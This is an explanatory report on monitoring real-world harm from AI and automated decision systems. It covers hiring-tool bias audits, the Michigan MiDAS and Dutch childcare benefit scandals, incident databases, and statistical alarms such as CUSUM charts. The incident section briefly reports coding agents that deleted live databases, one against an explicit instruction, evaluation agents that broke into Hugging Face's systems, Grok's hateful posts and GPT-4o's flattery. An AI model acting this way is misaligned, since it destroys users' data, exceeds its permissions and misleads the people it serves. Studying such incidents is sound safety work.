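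A benefits agency could use nearly all of this, comparing the model's denials with the results of full reviews and appeals. But back-testing can miss harm to people the model wrongly rejects. A bank learns whether the borrowers it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether those it rejected would have, so a model that turned away thousands of reliable borrowers could still predict defaults accurately among those it accepted. The supervisors were mainly concerned with harm to banks, and their current guidance defines model risk as potential "adverse financial consequences".

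New guidance replaced the 2011 text on 17 April 2026, as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps outcomes analysis but lets each bank decide when to do it, and omits the annual review and the advice on overrides. The supervisors expect it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, but they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices.

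The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank therefore has official advice on comparing a credit model's forecasts with real defaults, but not on checking an AI agent that handles customers' disputes. For such systems, the guidance refers banks to their own risk management practices. In its announcement, the OCC said it planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

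### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is a better test of what legal duties achieve, because researchers have examined what employers published under it. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to have an independent auditor check it every year for racial and gender bias. Employers must also post a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they use the tool.

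The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. The ratio measures outcomes, but it does not show whether the tool rejected people who would have done the job well.

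For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search for the documents of 391 employers, about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. The data cannot show whether the other 95 percent or so, for which students found no audit report, were breaking the law. The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Employers judge for themselves whether their use meets these conditions.

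An employer with no published audit may therefore have no such tool, may have decided that the law does not apply, or may have done an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer has complied. Employers also have a financial reason not to publish an audit, because a discrimination case based on it could cost much more than the maximum fine, which the researchers put at $547,500 a year.

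*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined the audits that employers and vendors published. Hundreds of hours of searching turned up 44 reports, containing 116 audits, from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. In the earlier study, 96 percent of ratios were above 0.8, but both findings can be true. The earlier study's 386 ratios came from only 13 reports, so the other 4 percent is about 15 low ratios, enough for every report to contain one.

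A more serious problem is that in 83 percent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could change the results. Suppose the tool in the example above also assessed 50 applicants of unknown sex, all of them women. If the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 / 150, or 27 percent. If it advanced them all, the rate would be 90 / 150, or 60 percent. The men's rate was 50 percent, so the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. By this method, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure fell to 28 percent.

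Some audits did not measure the tool's real effects. Most used historical data from real applicants, but 16 percent of the reports used test data, which the law allows when there is too little historical data. In at least one case, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. The law also lets auditors pool historical data from several employers, and an applicant who reads a pooled report cannot tell how much of it concerns the company they are applying to. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seem to include results from the same underlying analyses.

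The law also requires a new audit every year, but the researchers found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Even then, many reports omitted the tool's version number, so the two years are hard to compare.

### Audits of the regulators and of government AI

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes the audit's scope. DCI has a stake in the subject because it carries out bias audits.

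The auditors checked 32 companies that the department had already reviewed. The department had found one problem and the auditors found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post. The sample is small, but the choice of companies is unlikely to explain the difference, because both reviews covered the same ones. The department relied on complaints and had received two in two years. That is poor evidence that few employers broke the law, because 75 percent of the auditors' test calls went to the wrong place, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

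According to the comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the auditors explained that the department had trouble spotting breaches when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. Wright and colleagues, working as outsiders, faced the same obstacle. The comptroller's audit tested whether the city could find breaches of the law, so it does not show whether any of the hiring tools discriminated.

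Audits of governments' own AI have found similar gaps. In April 2025 New York State's comptroller reported on four state agencies, which used AI for tasks including monitoring prisoners' phone calls and catching fraudulent driving licence applications. Public Personnel Law (2025) quotes the report's finding that there was too little central guidance and oversight to check that the systems were reliable. A 2026 audit criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That is progress, but the list may still be incomplete, and nobody can monitor the results of tools it omits.

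In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit checked each of nine algorithms that the Dutch government used against requirements for governance, data and model quality, privacy and IT security. Three met all the basic requirements. The other six had problems ranging from weak control over the algorithm's performance and effects to the risk of unauthorised access. The results for these nine cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for the whole government.

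### Whether legal duties produce monitoring or paperwork

Critics of monitoring laws argue that they produce documents instead of knowledge. New York City offers good examples, such as an audit of randomly generated scores, which cannot show how a hiring tool performs. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no failing result in any of that auditor's published audits.

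But the law also led employers to publish figures that most would probably have kept private. More than half of the published audits contained at least one low ratio, which could help someone sue the employer. Researchers could also find the flaws in the audits only because the law had made employers publish them. Nobody has shown that the law made employers monitor more than they otherwise would have, or that it reduced discrimination. Showing either would require a comparison with similar employers outside the city, or with the same employers before 2023.

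The evidence fits the narrower conclusion that the details of a legal duty matter a great deal. The federal audits of unemployment claims are also required by law, and they produce actual error rates. Agencies cannot declare their own decisions out of scope or substitute another state's claims for their own. Employers in New York City have much more freedom on both points. Funding may also explain part of the difference, since full investigations are expensive and the federal government pays for its audits.

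Harm can continue even under a well-designed duty to measure it. Many improper denials were still unresolved when the federal audits ended. Local Law 144 requires no remedy for a low impact ratio.

In the EU, whether regulators can check how often AI systems are wrong will depend largely on the Commission's guidance for monitoring plans, due in September 2027. Its template could require providers to obtain a random sample of decisions from deployers and compare them with later appeals or full reviews. That would be demanding, but it would give regulators an error rate to check. If the template required only a description of the monitoring process, a provider could complete it without knowing its system's error rate.

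## Incident reports of harm that no intruder caused

Intrusion detection can miss harm done by an authorised AI system, because a wrongful benefit denial breaks no access rule and matches no attack signature. Anomaly detection might react if denials tripled overnight, but a model that has wrongly denied one claim in ten since its first day looks normal, because the detector's baseline includes those denials.

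This argument could be correct but matter little if such harm were rare or someone always caught it quickly. Documented cases give some idea of how long the harm can last, which signs of it staff could have seen, and who eventually noticed it. They are not a fair sample, because journalists, auditors and courts mostly examine systems that went badly wrong.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide whether people had committed benefit fraud. It flagged 53,633 cases. The state later reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 percent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

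The agency then turned to about 28,000 cases that the computer had identified but staff had also worked on. By May 2017 it had checked 14,454 of these and overturned 47.5 percent, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Staff involvement may have reduced errors, though the two groups of cases could have differed in other ways, and it was still a poor safeguard if nearly half of the findings the agency checked were wrong.

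In 72 percent of these reversals, the problem was that the agency had spread quarterly wage figures evenly over the weeks. Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight. The average over the whole quarter is $500 a week, so the worker seems to have been earning while on benefits. The wage record is correct, the worker has told the truth, and the software has worked as designed. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

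An intrusion detection system would have raised no alert, because MiDAS was the agency's own program and used the agency's records to make decisions for the agency.

Appeal results were a useful signal of the system's errors. In February 2016 the state auditor found that only 8 percent of appeals had ended with the fraud finding upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Innocent people may be more likely to appeal, so this figure alone could not show whether the uncontested findings were sound. Michigan's final review covered people who had not appealed. There were 62,784 such cases, involving 49,910 people, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). The state reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70 percent. The appeals made the system look somewhat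 worse than this review did, but a manager would still have been right to act on them.

The agency's own failings also made appeals a weaker signal. In April 2016 the auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given accused people adequate notice, so they could not appeal in time. A manager who tracked only the number of appeals might have taken a low figure as good news.

Much of the pressure to investigate came from outside the agency. Claimants sued in 2015. FOX 17 (2016), a local television station, had spent about a year reporting on innocent people who faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars. The Associated Press (2017) reported that Sander Levin, a member of Congress, had requested the inquiry that produced the 93 percent figure, and that the state had reassigned the agency's director. The agency had ended automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, about 22 months after the first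 of the cases it later reviewed.

Michigan owed $20.8 million in refunds and dropped criminal charges against 186 people (Associated Press, *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases*, 2017). It later agreed to pay another $20 million to settle the claimants' lawsuit, which alleged that it had seized pay and tax refunds without due process (State of Michigan, 2022). A court approved the settlement in January 2024 (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). Counting successful plaintiffs would miss most of the harm, because the class had only about 3,000 members. It was that small partly because the state's Supreme Court had restricted it to people from whom the unemployment agency first collected money on or after 9 March 2015.

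### The Dutch childcare benefit model

The Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications by risk, and its staff investigated those with high scores. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch national as an indicator of risk, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. That year a parliamentary inquiry described how officials had demanded that parents repay large sums, sometimes over small paperwork errors.

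The wider scandal harmed tens of thousands of parents. The model caused only part of this harm, because the law on repayments was harsh and officials also opened investigations for other reasons. The case is still a clear example of authorised harm. The model's designers had chosen to include nationality, so neither a test of the software against its specification nor a search for intruders would have found anything wrong. The authority could have compared the nationalities of the people it investigated with those of all applicants, or followed what happened to parents who objected. Instead, the parents and their lawyers, the national ombudsman, journalists and a few members of parliament exposed the problem over several years.

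### Failures that people noticed quickly

Some failures caused by authorised changes come to light almost at once. In July 2025 xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, released an update that relaxed its safety filters. Shortly afterwards, according to Stanford HAI, Grok was producing antisemitic and violent posts on the social network X and praising Hitler when users prompted it. xAI had made the change itself and the chatbot kept answering, so a tool that watched for break-ins or outages would have had little to detect. The failure was visible in the posts, and users shared screenshots of them within hours. xAI deleted the posts and suspended Grok's text replies. The number of people who saw the posts is not known.

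Grok's posts were public, so a single user could alert others. MiDAS sent each accusation to one person, who could not see that thousands of others had received one too. Most decisions that organisations delegate to AI, such as those on loans, job applications and benefits, are similarly private.

A developer may also struggle to explain what its own update did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes "had looked beneficial individually" but may have caused the problem in combination. If so, testing each change separately could have missed it.

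AI agents can do damage that is immediately obvious and hard to undo. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a live database, although he had told it to make no changes. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes later cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms. An agent made by Cursor reportedly deleted the live database of the company PocketOS while working on a task in a test environment. Another agent reportedly deleted the database of DataTalks.Club along with its snapshots, which are copies saved at earlier times.

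If an agent deletes a database that its account has permission to delete, it breaks no access rule. Security software might still flag the deletion as unusual, and the company will notice when its service stops working. Outcome monitoring adds little here because the damage is complete by the time anyone detects it. Tighter permissions would help more, as would backups that the agent cannot reach.

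In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the evaluation group METR described in an investigation published in August. The incident was both an intrusion at Hugging Face and a failure by OpenAI to notice what its own systems were doing.

### Whether security teams could take this on

Security managers might reply that none of this requires a new department. They already store logs, run alerting software and have staff on call who know how to shut a system down, so an organisation could have them watch for harmful decisions too.

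An alert that fires when judges overturn more than half of the fraud findings they hear in a month is no harder to build than one that fires after repeated failed logins. Michigan's agency would probably have triggered it early, since only 8 percent of its findings survived appeal. Preventing database deletions is even closer to ordinary security work, because limiting what an account may do is a standard control.

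Security teams would need different records to investigate harm that no intruder caused. According to Ezell and colleagues, an investigator explaining an AI agent's mistake may need the user's prompts, the agent's written reasoning and actions, documentation of the system, and details of the tools the agent used. A security team that stores only logins and network traffic could establish which account deleted a database and when, but not whether the agent had misread an instruction or received a bad one. Public incident reports usually lack this information too, because companies consider it sensitive.

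Other people often hold the evidence about benefit decisions. The tribunal has the appeal results, and the call centre has the complaints. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that signs of an incident can be spread over partner companies, cloud providers and the makers of other applications, so nobody sees all of them. It adds that developers and deployers may be unable to detect some thinly spread harms unless the people affected report them. A security team could collect those reports, but someone who knows unemployment law would have to judge whether each complaint was justified.

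So a security team could sensibly run the alerts and lead the response, provided the claims department supplies the outcome data and decides what counts as an error. The risk is that the organisation adds this work to the security team's job without giving the team the data or a definition of an error.

### How many failures raise no alert

In *Evaluation Blindness*, the independent researcher Bajaj (2026) tried to measure how common silent failures are. Bajaj gathered 36 incidents from court documents, regulators' filings, academic papers, company reports and the press, and classed 19 of them (53 percent) as silent. In one incident in the paper, Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip. The airline had no such policy, and a Canadian tribunal held it liable. The chatbot had answered promptly and in fluent English, so nothing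 looked wrong to anyone monitoring errors or response times. It is unknown how many other customers got the same advice.

Bajaj's percentages translate into these numbers of cases:

| Kind of failure | Public incidents | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance, such as invented legal citations | 13 | 8 |
| Integration with other software, such as out-of-date documents | 10 | 4 |
| Evaluation, where the checks themselves were faulty | 5 | 5 |
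| Infrastructure, such as overloaded servers | 4 | 0 |
| Drift in the model's behaviour | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 36 | 19 |

The pattern makes sense because overloaded servers produce error messages, which ordinary monitoring picks up, while an invented citation looks like a real one. But the 53 percent figure is much less reliable than it appears.

The paper's abstract refers to 50 "real-world production incidents", but 14 of these are composites that Bajaj built from anonymised company experiences. Bajaj excluded them from the 53 percent figure, and argues that they did not distort the result because including them gives 52 percent. This is weak evidence, because Bajaj both constructed the composites and decided which of them were silent.

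Evaluation failures are silent by the paper's definition, and without them the figure is 14 of 31, or 45 percent. Only Bajaj labelled the full set of incidents. A second engineer independently labelled 20 of them and agreed each time on the kind of failure, but nobody checked Bajaj's judgement of whether an alert had fired, which matters most here. One of the paper's leading examples is Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, whose false figures led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people. Horizon is an excellent example of a silent failure, but it was conventional software rather than AI.

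A bigger problem is that Bajaj selected cases with documented harm. When an alert leads staff to fix a fault in ten minutes, there is usually no court case, so the sample probably has too many silent failures. But it also cannot include failures that nobody has discovered, all of which are silent, and there is no reason to expect these two biases to cancel out. Even a random sample of 36 incidents would only narrow the true share of silent failures to between 37 and 68 percent. The study is good evidence that silent failures are a large part of the AI harm that reaches courts, regulators and the press, but not that about half of all AI failures are silent.

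A much larger study, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), analysed internal incident records from Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for business customers. It covered hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024, found partly by searching incident titles for words such as "GPT". People, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3 percent of these incidents, and automated monitors detected the rest. People reported only 13.7 percent of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services.

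Most of these incidents were probably outages or similar faults rather than wrong answers, so the 38.3 percent is mainly a finding about such faults. Chen and colleagues examined a smaller set of severe incidents by hand and found that 49.8 percent involved slow or failing services and 35.7 percent involved failed deployments. In the remaining 14.5 percent, the model returned a result without an error message, but the result was bad or a content filter had malfunctioned. They say that users often report this last type of incident, but do not give a percentage.

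One monitor in the study raises an alarm if more than 4 percent of a service's requests fail within an hour. Bad answers are harder to catch because the monitor counts a request that returns a fluent but false answer as a success. At the benefits agency, the same monitor would count every wrongful denial as a success, as long as the letter went out.

Many of the AI services were also new, with 45.9 percent still in development or preview, and their monitors were less varied than those of other services. When these monitors raised an alarm, it was false 11 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for other services. Microsoft's monitoring may well have improved since early 2024. The records contain only incidents that people or monitors eventually detected, so the study cannot show how many bad answers went unreported.

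### What the incident databases contain

Public databases collect reports of incidents at many organisations, mostly from the news. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. These totals can still change because editors keep adding incidents to earlier years. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a second database that uses software to scan news in several languages. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026.

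The closest published figure for how much AI harm involves intruders comes from MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to label the AI Incident Database's entries. It labels about half of them as intentional, but intentional harm does not require a break-in. The most common AI purpose in the tracker is making deepfake videos, and most of the incidents it attributes to malicious actors are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. A scammer can make a fake video of a doctor selling a miracle cream with an ordinary account on a video tool, without breaking into any computer system.

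Atherton sorted the 109 entries that the AI Incident Database added between February and April 2026. The largest group was 22 scams that used fake or manipulated media. Only five entries were mainly about cybersecurity or hostile automation, and one of those involved a program that used OpenAI's software to post spam on websites. Seven entries concerned agents and similar software that went wrong in ordinary use, including the deleted databases.

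Another seven concerned police, government services and other institutional decisions. In one, the AI phone system of Washington state's licensing department reportedly failed to provide service in Spanish to callers who asked for it. The system was answering calls, so only the callers, or someone who listened to a sample of calls, could have noticed the failure. In another, a facial recognition error reportedly led to a woman spending months in jail.

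These figures support the claim that most reported AI harm involves no intruder. They are less informative about organisations that deploy AI, because many entries describe criminals who misuse a public tool to harm strangers. Outcome monitoring at a benefits agency, for example, would not prevent that.

The labels also have limits. In a pilot study for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two human reviewers and eight language models independently classified ten incidents, a very small sample. All the models did reasonably well on the group of labels that includes intent, so the rough split between intentional and unintentional harm is probably sound. The reviewers agreed only modestly with each other on how severe the harms were, so the tracker's severity ratings deserve more caution.

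The entries rarely explain how an organisation found out about a failure. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports then in the database. The database's editors had hoped that developers and deployers would add their own accounts of what went wrong, as companies do in cybersecurity. Since the editors began seeking these accounts, only 5.8 percent of new incidents have had a response. Anyone repeating Bajaj's study on a larger scale would therefore often have to guess whether an alert had fired.

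### Why the counts do not give a rate of harm

The number of incidents in a database depends on how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how likely a harm is to become an entry. As a formula:

entries = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

The database alone cannot show what combination of changes in AI use, harms per use and the share of harms recorded produced the 55 percent rise from 2024 to 2025. If AI use doubled and the share of harms recorded stayed the same, harms per use fell by 22 percent, because 1.55 / 2 is about 0.78. If use and the share recorded both stayed the same, harms per use rose by 55 percent. The rise could also be due entirely to journalists writing more about AI.

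Incident databases probably record only a small share of harms, and that share varies greatly by type of harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) sets out six steps between a harm and a database entry. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and disclose it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit its definition of an incident. If only half of the remaining harms passed each step, one in 64 would be recorded.

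Wrongful benefit denials could fail to reach the incident databases for several reasons. A claimant may not know that the decision was wrong, or that software made it. Even if they do, journalists are unlikely to cover one person's denial. A shocking chatbot reply is easier to publicise because a screenshot is enough to show it. Mengesha and colleagues expect the databases to over-represent sudden, dramatic harm to English speakers, and to miss slow harm spread over many people, such as a credit model that penalises certain postcodes. Outcome monitoring is most needed for this slow, widespread harm.

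The figures also depend on where editors look. Atherton was searching news from southeastern Europe in early 2026, and several of the new entries were Croatian and Bulgarian health scams from 2024. These additions make the record more complete, but they don't show whether such scams became more common in 2026. The OECD's software groups news stories over a four-day window, so it may count a story that returns to the news weeks later as a new incident.

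It is unclear what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, especially when one model harms many people. A database could reasonably count Michigan's roughly 44,000 reversed cases as one incident and a single fake advertisement as another. Definitions also differ on whether to include events that nearly caused harm.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate a rate for one serious type of harm. They looked at conversations in which US users sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked how often the chatbot encouraged these or failed to discourage them. Their results look like this, with the percentages calculated from their totals:

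| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |
| Individual cases found in the OECD database | 1 | 3 |

By these estimates, more people received harmful responses, but each conversation was less likely to contain one. The tripling of cases in the database is therefore not enough to show that chatbots were becoming more dangerous. A regulator would care about the extra 1.6 million harmful responses, while a developer would want to know that its safeguards were improving.

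The estimates are rough. The researchers took OpenAI's figures for how well its models handled difficult test conversations and applied them to ordinary conversations with every major chatbot. Ordinary conversations may be easier to handle, and other chatbots may be worse. When the researchers ran simulations to allow for uncertainty, they estimated a 59 percent probability that use had risen while harm per conversation fell, and a 10 percent probability that harm per conversation had risen. The trend was too weak to classify in the remaining 32 percent of simulations.

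New reporting laws may not produce a full public record of these harms. Mengesha and colleagues say the EU's AI Act does not require authorities to combine or publish the serious-incident reports they receive. For harms too private or too widespread for incident reports, they recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems.

Deployers can estimate error rates better than outside researchers can, because they know how often they have used their own systems. If a benefits agency's model has denied 20,000 claims this year and full reviews of 400 randomly chosen denials find 48 errors, the agency can estimate that about 12 percent of its denials, or 2,400, were wrong. It can do this even if none of those claimants has appealed or spoken to a journalist.

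## How quickly outcome monitoring can detect harm

A benefits agency can get a fair estimate of how many of its denials are wrong from a single random sample. Detecting a rise in that number is harder, because samples differ from month to month even when nothing has changed. How quickly the agency detects a rise depends mainly on how many decisions staff review, how large the rise is and how many false alarms the agency is willing to investigate.

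### A worked example

Suppose the agency's model decides 10,000 claims a month. The agency must first choose a harm to monitor, here wrongful denials. It also needs ground truth, so experienced adjudicators rebuild a random sample of cases from the evidence. Reviews from the model's first months set a baseline for wrongful denials of 1 percent of all decisions, or about 100 a month. A routine update later raises the rate to 2 percent, so the agency wrongly denies another 100 claims every month.

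If staff review 200 random decisions a month, they can expect to find two wrongful denials before the update and four after it, but the actual number varies. When many cases each have a small, independent chance of being wrong, the number of errors roughly follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is λ, the probability of finding exactly k errors is:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Before the update, λ is 2. The formula gives a 13.5 percent chance of finding no errors in a month, 27.1 percent for one, 27.1 for two, 18.0 for three, 9.0 for four and 3.6 for five. These add up to 98.3 percent, so staff would find six or more errors in 1.7 percent of ordinary months. An agency that set its alarm at six would have a false alarm about once every five years.

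After the update, λ is 4 and the probability of six or more errors is 21 percent. The alarm takes nearly five months to go off on average (1 / 0.215), by which time the agency has wrongly denied about 465 more people than usual. The chance that a whole year passes without an alarm is 5 percent.

The agency can shorten the wait by lowering the threshold or by reviewing more decisions:

| Decisions reviewed a month | Errors that trigger the alarm | Chance of a false alarm each month | Chance of detection each month | Average wait | Extra wrongful denials by then |
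|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 5.3% | 37% | 2.7 months | 270 |
| 200 | 6 | 1.7% | 21% | 4.7 months | 465 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 1.4% | 70% | 1.4 months | 140 |

A larger sample helps because chance variation grows only with the square root of the expected number of errors. With 200 reviews, the update adds two errors to a count that typically varies by about 1.4. With 1,000 reviews, it adds ten to a count that varies by about 3.2.

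When an alarm goes off, staff have to find out whether it was chance. They could quickly review another 1,000 decisions and treat the problem as real if they find 15 or more errors. This second check lets the agency set a low threshold for the first alarm without acting on many false ones. If the first alarm goes off at five errors, the average wait falls to three months, and a false alarm passes both stages about once every 19 years. In ordinary times, the agency would review an average of about 250 decisions a month.

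Reviewing only denials would also help, since an approved claim cannot be a wrongful denial. If the model denies 2,000 of the 10,000 claims, then 200 randomly chosen denials should contain 10 wrongful ones before the update and about 19 after it. Reviewing those 200 is nearly as informative as reviewing 1,000 decisions drawn from all claims.

The baseline error rate is easy to get wrong. If the agency based its 1 percent on 20 errors in 2,000 reviews, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.6 to 1.5 percent. At 1.5 percent, the alarm set at six errors would go off falsely in 8 percent of months instead of 1.7 percent. Participants in NIST's workshops listed baselines and alarm thresholds among the gaps in current practice, and Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor as an open question. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they recognise only half, a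 sample of 200 reveals about as many errors as a sample of 100 would if they recognised them all.

After confirming the problem, the agency has to find the cause, stop the harm and reopen the affected cases. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, recommends passing such alarms to a governance body, which has the tool repaired, or shut down if repair is not feasible. It also advises setting the shutdown criteria before the tool is launched. If the agency starts debating these criteria only after the alarm, it takes longer to stop the harm, and each month of delay adds 100 wrongful denials.

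### When reviewers find no errors

A clean sample is reassuring, but it does not show that the error rate is zero. If a fraction p of decisions is wrong, the probability that n random decisions contain no errors is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one at which a clean sample would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3 / n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

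If the agency's staff review 200 decisions and find no wrongful denials, the rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent, or 150 people a month. If they find none in 1,000 decisions, the upper limit is 0.3 percent, or 30 people a month. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, they would need to review 3,000 decisions and find none. These limits hold only if staff review a random sample, so 3,000 cases without a complaint are not a substitute.

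### Cumulative-sum charts

A monthly threshold ignores what happened in earlier months. Suppose that staff find 4, 5, 3 and 5 errors in the four months after the update. No month reaches the threshold of six, so there is no alarm. But staff have found 17 errors in four months, when they would normally expect eight. A total that high would occur by chance in fewer than one in 200 such periods.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, a method from 1954, uses this information by keeping a running total:

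S(this month) = max(0, S(last month) + errors found − k)

The constant k allows for normal errors, and the alarm goes off when S reaches a chosen limit. With k = 3, the four months above give totals of 1, 3, 3 and 5, so a limit of 4 would trigger an alarm in the fourth month. The total never falls below zero, so two good years cannot offset a new problem.

According to Bourazas's course slides, *Statistical Process Control* (2026), the best k for measurements that follow a bell curve is halfway between the normal level and the level the chart should detect. This value gives the shortest average wait to detect the change of any such chart with the same false-alarm rate. Here, the halfway point between two and four errors is 3. The exact optimum for counts is slightly lower, about 2.9, but a whole number is easier to use.

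For the agency's 200 monthly reviews, this chart takes 4.2 months on average to detect the change and gives a false alarm about once every seven years. It is slightly better on both measures than the monthly threshold of six. The advantage is larger if the agency wants very few false alarms. Raising the monthly threshold to seven would reduce false alarms to about one every 18 years, but detection would take nine months. A CUSUM with a limit of 5 gives a false alarm about every 16 years and detects the change in just over five months.

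According to the statistics software company SAS, each point on a conventional control chart uses one sample, while each point on a CUSUM uses all the samples so far. A small, lasting change therefore adds a little to the CUSUM's total every month, whereas random variation mostly cancels out. Bourazas notes that a CUSUM tuned for small changes reacts slowly to large ones. An agency could reasonably run a monthly threshold alongside the CUSUM to catch a sudden disaster, though this would cause a few more false alarms.

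The limits may also need local tuning. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) ran CUSUMs on simulated medical data to detect growing differences in error rates between patient groups. False alarms and missed changes depended much more on the particular sample of simulated patients than on the disease, and a limit that worked for one set of patients did not work for another. The agency's Poisson calculation has a similar weakness, because real errors can come in clusters, for instance when one employer sends in faulty wage records for hundreds of workers.

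### Getting more from each review

Full reviews are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to need fewer. For example, an agency can review more of the cases that are likely to be wrong. If staff are five times as likely to pick a denial when the model had low confidence in it, they will find more errors per review. But each error found among those low-confidence denials must count a fifth as much in the estimate, or the agency will overstate its error rate.

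Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combined this weighting with strata, which are groups of similar cases that each get a fixed share of the reviews. They tested the method on six datasets. On a private dataset of 342,035 cases with an error rate of 0.44 percent, 500 reviews chosen this way were about as precise as 3,160 random ones. The method was about nine times as efficient as random sampling on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images, but the gains were much smaller on the other four. On one of these, a breast cancer dataset, weighting alone was no better than random sampling with 50 reviews, and the combined method was 1.65 times as efficient.

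The method assumes that the model's scores give some indication of where its errors are. This assumption could fail after an update like the one that wrongly denied carers. If the model denied them with high confidence, staff would rarely pick their cases, and each error they did find would carry a large weight in the estimate, making it unstable. Keeping part of the sample purely random would protect against this.

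An organisation can also have an automated judge check every decision, then use human reviews to correct the judge's estimate of the error rate. Suppose the judge flags 3.5 percent of the month's decisions as wrong. Staff review a random sample of 200 and find four errors (2 percent), while the judge flags six of those 200 (3 percent). The judge seems to overstate the error rate by one percentage point, so the corrected estimate is 2.5 percent. The correction removes the judge's bias on average, even if the judge is poor, but a poor judge makes the estimate little more precise than human reviews alone would.

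Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, used this idea to build an alarm. In their experiments, each time step supplied one case with a correct answer and 15 without. On an image task, the true error rate passed the limit at step 600. Their alarm went off at about step 760, compared with step 800 for a method that used only the correct answers. On a question-answering task, the error rate passed the limit at step 280. Their alarm went off at about step 500, and the other method's at about step 530. These gains were modest, but stronger automated judges produced larger ones.

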